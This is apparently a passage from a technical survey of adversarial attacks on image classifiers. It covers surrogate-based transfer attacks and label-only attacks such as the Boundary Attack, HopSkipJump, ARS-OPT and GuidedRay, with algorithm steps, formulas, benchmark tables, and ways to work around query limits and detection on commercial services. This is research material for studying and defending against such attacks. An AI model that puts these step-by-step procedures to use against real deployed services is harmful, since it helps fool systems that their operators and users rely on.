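Athalye and colleagues used these methods on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. The team broke six of those completely, leaving at most 9% accuracy, and partly broke the other. Adversarial training with PGD, which didn't rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 0.031.

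An attacker can also give up on the target's gradient, either by searching with labels alone or by using the gradient of another model.

### Borrowing a gradient from a surrogate

Adversarial examples computed on one model often fool another, even if the two have different designs and training data. An attacker can therefore run FGM, BIM or PGD on a surrogate model and submit the resulting image to the target. The attacker doesn't need the target's gradients, which may be masked or private, and can check the result with a single query.

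Carlini and colleagues recommend using a surrogate that is as similar to the target as possible and trained on the same data. If the target has a defence, the same network without the defence is a good surrogate. Attacking several surrogates at once also helps.

Images that barely fool the surrogate are less likely to fool the target. In the longer of their two papers, Carlini and Wagner required the target class's logit to exceed every other logit by a set margin. A margin of 20 was enough for nearly every image to transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, but transfer from an ordinary network to a distilled one required a margin of 40.

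Success rates can drop sharply on ImageNet-scale models. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) compares the momentum version of BIM with its own attack, ResPA, which is designed to produce images that transfer well. ViT and Swin are transformers, and the other models are convolutional networks.

| Target | Momentum BIM, Inception-v3 surrogate | Momentum BIM, ResNet-50 surrogate | ResPA, ResNet-50 surrogate |
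|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Inception-v3 | same model | 65.8% | 88.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 47.5% | same model | same model |
| VGG-19 | 59.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 49.0% | 91.7% | 98.0% |
| ViT | 33.5% | 49.5% | 75.5% |
| Swin | 24.8% | 45.1% | 71.3% |
| Two defended versions of Inception-v3 | 22% to 23% | 42% to 43% | 73% to 75% |

Changing the surrogate from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 raises the success rate of momentum BIM on DenseNet-121 from 49% to 92%. An attacker without access to the target can't easily know which surrogate will work better.

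A strong white-box attack can also transfer badly. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) finds that plain BIM transfers worst of the gradient attacks it compares, because its perturbations fit the surrogate too closely. Momentum reduces this problem. Among the attacks it compares that transform the image, OPS has the highest average, 91.2% over eight ordinary models and five defences. OPS computes gradients under many image transformations and random perturbations.

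Attacks can remain almost as successful when transferred between similar models. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested attacks on medical-image classifiers. With white-box access, iterative attacks succeeded at least 97.7% of the time, and FGSM 91.5%. Attacks transferred between different vision transformers still succeeded 91.1% to 93.4% of the time on average.

Even a near-identical surrogate can be unreliable. Siddique and Hoque's l∞ PGD images fooled the full-precision LeNet-5 far more often than they fooled its 8-bit copy.

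## Can an attack that sees only labels match PGD?

With enough queries, an attack that sees only labels can come close to the best gradient attacks, and on one defended network such an attack did slightly better than BIM. Repeated noise and contrast reduction do much worse because, unlike the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, they don't use the labels to decide where to search next.

### How the Boundary Attack works

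Unlike FGM, BIM and PGD, the Boundary Attack starts from an error and works back towards the original:

1. Find an image that the model misclassifies, however distorted it is.
2. Take a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same.
3. Query the label. If it is still wrong, take a small step towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong. Otherwise return to the last accepted image.
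5. Repeat from step 2 until the steps towards the original have shrunk almost to zero.

Brendel and colleagues found the starting image by drawing every pixel at random until the model misclassified the image. By default, Foolbox uses its blended-noise search instead, so the attack starts from the image that a simple noise attack would return. For a targeted attack, the starting image is a picture from the target class.

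The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways step, about half of those steps should leave the label wrong. The attack shortens the step if far fewer do, and lengthens it if the share is close to half or higher. It adjusts the step towards the original in a similar way. In Foolbox, both steps start at 1% of the current distance, and each adjustment multiplies or divides a step size by 1.5.

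The attack uses each label only to decide whether to keep one random step, so progress is slow on large images. In a rough calculation for a flat boundary and an image with d values, most sideways steps fail if they are longer than about 1/√d of the current distance to the original. A successful step allows a move towards the original of about 1/d of that distance. A large reduction in distance therefore takes on the order of 100,000 steps for an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values.

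### Did it match the best gradient attacks?

Rauber and colleagues state that the Boundary Attack finds perturbations as small as those of the best gradient-based attacks. The evidence comes from Brendel and colleagues, who compared the Boundary Attack with three gradient attacks on the same networks. One, DeepFool, repeatedly approximates the model as linear and steps to the nearest boundary. The table gives their results as median l2 lengths, converted using the assumption that the three ImageNet networks had their usual input sizes.

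| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DeepFool | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.3 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Boundary Attack | 1.7 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

The claim holds on CIFAR-10, where the Boundary Attack's perturbations are about 2% shorter than DeepFool's. On the other four networks, they are 12% to 28% longer than those of the best gradient attack. "Nearly as small" would be more accurate, although the Boundary Attack beats Carlini and Wagner's attack on four of the five networks. The comparison doesn't include BIM or PGD.

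The claim also depends on very many queries. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack averaged 1.2 million label queries per image. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 of each. Foolbox's default limit of 25,000 steps is probably too low to reproduce the published distances on ImageNet.

Gradient masking had little effect on the attack. Brendel and colleagues ran it on defensively distilled networks, on which their FGSM failed completely. The attack's median perturbation was 8% longer than on the ordinary network for MNIST and 52% longer for CIFAR-10.

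### HopSkipJump and the direction of the boundary

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, reduced the number of queries by combining many labels into one estimate of direction. The Boundary Attack discards a step that restores the correct label, but HopSkipJump uses it as evidence of where the boundary lies. Each iteration t has four steps:

1. Run a binary search between the current misclassified image and the original, and stop just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
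2. Add B tiny random perturbations to this point, one at a time, and query each label.
3. Use the labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it.
4. Move in that direction by the current distance to the original divided by √t. Halve the move until the model misclassifies the result, then start the next iteration.

Write x for the point on the boundary, u₁ to u_B for random directions of length 1, and h for the size of the perturbations. Let φ_b be +1 if the model misclassifies x + hu_b and −1 if it doesn't. The estimate is

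v = (1/B) Σ φ_b u_b

Random directions that lead to an error count positively and the others negatively. Their components along the boundary tend to cancel, while their components across it add up. In practice, Chen and colleagues subtract the mean φ value from each φ value and divide by B − 1, which reduces the estimate's variance when one label is much more common than the other.

At the decision boundary, the normal points in the same direction as the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. HopSkipJump can therefore estimate the gradient's direction, v, from labels alone. Its l2 version moves along v, and its l∞ version moves along sign(v), just as FGSM moves along the sign of the true gradient.

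For example, the four-pixel model barely returns B at a point where its score is just below zero. Of the sixteen ways to move every pixel up or down by 0.001 from that point, ten give the label B and six give A. Adding the ten directions, subtracting the six and dividing by sixteen gives (−0.5, 0.25, −0.25, 0.5), which points in exactly the same direction as the gradient. At the original image, all sixteen moves give A, so the same sum is zero and doesn't reveal the gradient's direction.

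### Why labels near the boundary are worth more

A query provides one bit of information when the label is equally likely to change or stay the same. If only 1% of draws change the label, each query provides about 0.08 bits on average. When noise is added repeatedly to the original image, the model usually returns the same label every time, but close to the decision boundary about half of the draws change the label.

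The attacker has to be very close for this to work. For a nearly flat boundary at distance r from the point, Chen and colleagues bound the share of perturbations of size h that cross it by

(2/c) · e^(−c²/2), where c = √(d − 2) · r/h

On CIFAR-10, if r is a tenth of h, fewer than one perturbation in ten million crosses the boundary. This is the same √d effect that weakens random noise, and it is why every iteration begins with a binary search. The search takes about 18 queries at the default precision for l2 on CIFAR-10, while the estimate uses 100 in the first iteration and more in later ones.

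A formula by Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, gives the accuracy of such an estimate. If the attacker uses B random directions at right angles to one another, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true direction averages

(2(B − 1)/π + 1)/d

With 100 labels on CIFAR-10, the cosine between HopSkipJump's first gradient estimate and the true gradient is about 0.14. This figure treats the 100 sampled directions as perpendicular, which is nearly true in 3,072 dimensions. To reach a flat boundary at distance r, a perturbation along the estimate must be about 7r long, compared with 22r for the best of 100 noise draws. Later iterations can improve on the first estimate.

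The difference is larger when the attacker wants a direction closer to the gradient. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, bound the number of random sign patterns an attacker must draw on CIFAR-10 for an even chance that one has a cosine of at least 0.1 with the gradient. Their bound is about 1.5 × 10¹³ (printed as 1.5¹³, apparently a misprint), but it is loose, and a normal approximation gives about 46 million. HopSkipJump's estimator reaches the same cosine with about fifty labels queried near the decision boundary.

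### Distance against number of queries

Chen and colleagues started the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump from the same kind of blended-noise image. The table shows the median distance for untargeted attacks on normally trained networks.

| Dataset and norm | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST, l2 | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
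| CIFAR-10, l2 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, l2 | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, l2 | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | Boundary Attack | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | HopSkipJump | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

HopSkipJump does at least as well after 5,000 queries as the Boundary Attack does after 20,000, except on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with an l∞ budget of 8/255, it succeeds on about 70% of images within 1,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack needs 20,000 to do the same. PGD with a similar budget fooled Zhang and colleagues' normally trained network on every image.

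Label-only attacks need far more queries on ImageNet. The network there is a ResNet-50, on which DeepFool had a median distance of about 0.11 in the earlier comparison. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's perturbations are still nearly eight times as long as DeepFool's, and the Boundary Attack's are about 25 times as long. These ratios are approximate because the two papers used different images.

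Chen and colleagues report that targeted HopSkipJump matches BIM and Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries. They give average distances of 0.014 in l∞ for BIM and 0.33 in l2 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The 0.33 is the same figure Carlini and Wagner published for their own network, so Chen and colleagues are probably comparing attacks on different models. They also compare HopSkipJump's median distances with the other attacks' averages.

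A better comparison uses an adversarially trained MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues released. With an l∞ budget of 0.3 and 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images and BIM on 7.4%. HopSkipJump's result corresponds to a robust accuracy of 87.6%. Mądry and colleagues measured 90.4% in their own PGD test, though perhaps not on exactly the same network.

A label-only attack can match PGD-style attacks on a small, defended model, although BIM's lower success rate may be partly due to poor settings or unhelpful gradients.

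### Label-only attacks of 2025 and 2026

Many newer attacks search for a direction instead of a path along the boundary. They look for the direction in which the original image has to move the least before its label changes. Measuring that distance for one direction takes a binary search, but comparing a new direction with the best one so far can take a single query. The attacker moves the original image by the current best distance in the new direction, and if the label is wrong there, the new direction is at least as good.

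Xu and colleagues' ARS-OPT attack adds momentum to this search and estimates each change of direction at a point slightly ahead of the current one. A second version, PARS-OPT, also uses gradients from surrogate models. The table shows the mean l2 distance of untargeted attacks on Swin Transformer, an ImageNet classifier. The low-resolution version of ARS-OPT draws its random directions as 56 by 56 pixel patterns, so it has fewer dimensions to search.

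| Attack on Swin Transformer | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| ARS-OPT | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| ARS-OPT, low-resolution directions | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 12.7 | 3.2 |

A distance of 4.0 is a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 brightness levels. ARS-OPT loses its advantage on the older Inception-v4, where a 2020 attack called QEBA has a mean distance of 3.7 after 10,000 queries, compared with 3.9 for the low-resolution version of ARS-OPT.

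Xu and colleagues also attacked a classifier based on CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained on images and text. They counted an attack as successful if the l2 distance was below about 12.3, roughly the length of an l∞ sign step of 8/255. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT, an earlier label-only attack, succeeded on 19.4% of images, and ARS-OPT succeeded on 30.7% without a surrogate. PARS-OPT succeeded on 78.8% using gradients from two surrogate models, so much of its success on this model depends on those gradients.

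Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, studied targeted attacks in l∞, where even finding a usable direction is hard. GuidedRay takes an image from the target class and alters it by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise. It then marks each pixel plus or minus, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the same pixel in the image under attack, and tests the resulting pattern of signs with one query. Once a pattern reaches the target class, the attack flips blocks of signs and keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer. The table gives targeted success rates.

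| Model and l∞ budget | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 3.5% | 8.7% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, 0.03 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet, 0.2 | HopSkipJump | 15.0% | 18.3% | 35.5% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet, 0.2 | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, 0.03 | HopSkipJump | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
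| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, 0.03 | GuidedRay | 1.9% | 2.6% | 5.7% |

The ImageNet budget of 0.2 allows changes of up to 51 brightness levels, so the 40.2% success rate doesn't show that the attack produces faint perturbations. With thirty reference images of the target class instead of one, success on ImageNet after 5,000 queries rises to 77.4%.

Adversarial training stops most of these attacks. PGD did much better on Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, but its attacks were untargeted and therefore easier. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues report PGD results on the models they attacked.

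Liu and colleagues argue that, with enough queries, the sign-flipping search approaches the sign of the true gradient, which is what FGSM uses. The attacker doesn't need every sign. In earlier work they cite, recovering only the 20% to 30% of signs with the largest gradients was enough to fool the model on over 70% of images. Their attack starts from a pattern based on the image's frequencies, which requires no queries, and then flips the signs in connected regions together so that opposing changes don't cancel.

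### Query limits, detection and random outputs

Online services often limit how many images a user can submit and charge for each one. Google's image service, for example, allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, 5,000 queries take less than three minutes, but the 1.2 million that the Boundary Attack used on ResNet-50 take eleven hours for a single image. HopSkipJump can also send most of its queries in batches, while the Boundary Attack usually needs the label for one image before it can choose the next.

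Brendel and colleagues fooled Clarifai's commercial models for recognising brands and celebrities with an attack that used only the name of the top result. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 8 to 25 brightness levels, which left slightly visible noise in some images.

Rounding is another obstacle if the service accepts only ordinary image files. By default, HopSkipJump sets h to the current distance divided by d. On CIFAR-10 at a distance of 0.56, the random perturbations typically change each pixel value by less than a thousandth of a brightness level. Saving the image with 256 levels would erase nearly all of that change, so the attacker would need larger perturbations, which would make the estimate less accurate.

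A service can also look for many similar queries within a short time. Both the binary search and the direction estimate submit long runs of nearly identical images, which makes them easy to recognise. However, Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a defence that tracks earlier queries, detected none of their attacks.

Random outputs can make a share p of the labels near the boundary wrong. HopSkipJump's direction estimate then keeps the same average direction but needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many queries for the same accuracy, which is 56% more at p = 10%. Its binary search doesn't average over labels, so one wrong label can send it to the wrong side of the boundary.

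Chen and colleagues saw this problem with a defence that classifies many random points around the image and returns the majority label. HopSkipJump was unstable until they made its binary search less precise. It then succeeded on 82% of MNIST images at an l∞ budget of 0.3 with 2,000 queries, and on 93% at an l2 budget of 3. They suggest that defenders could instead restrict queries near the boundary, or return "unknown" for low-confidence inputs.
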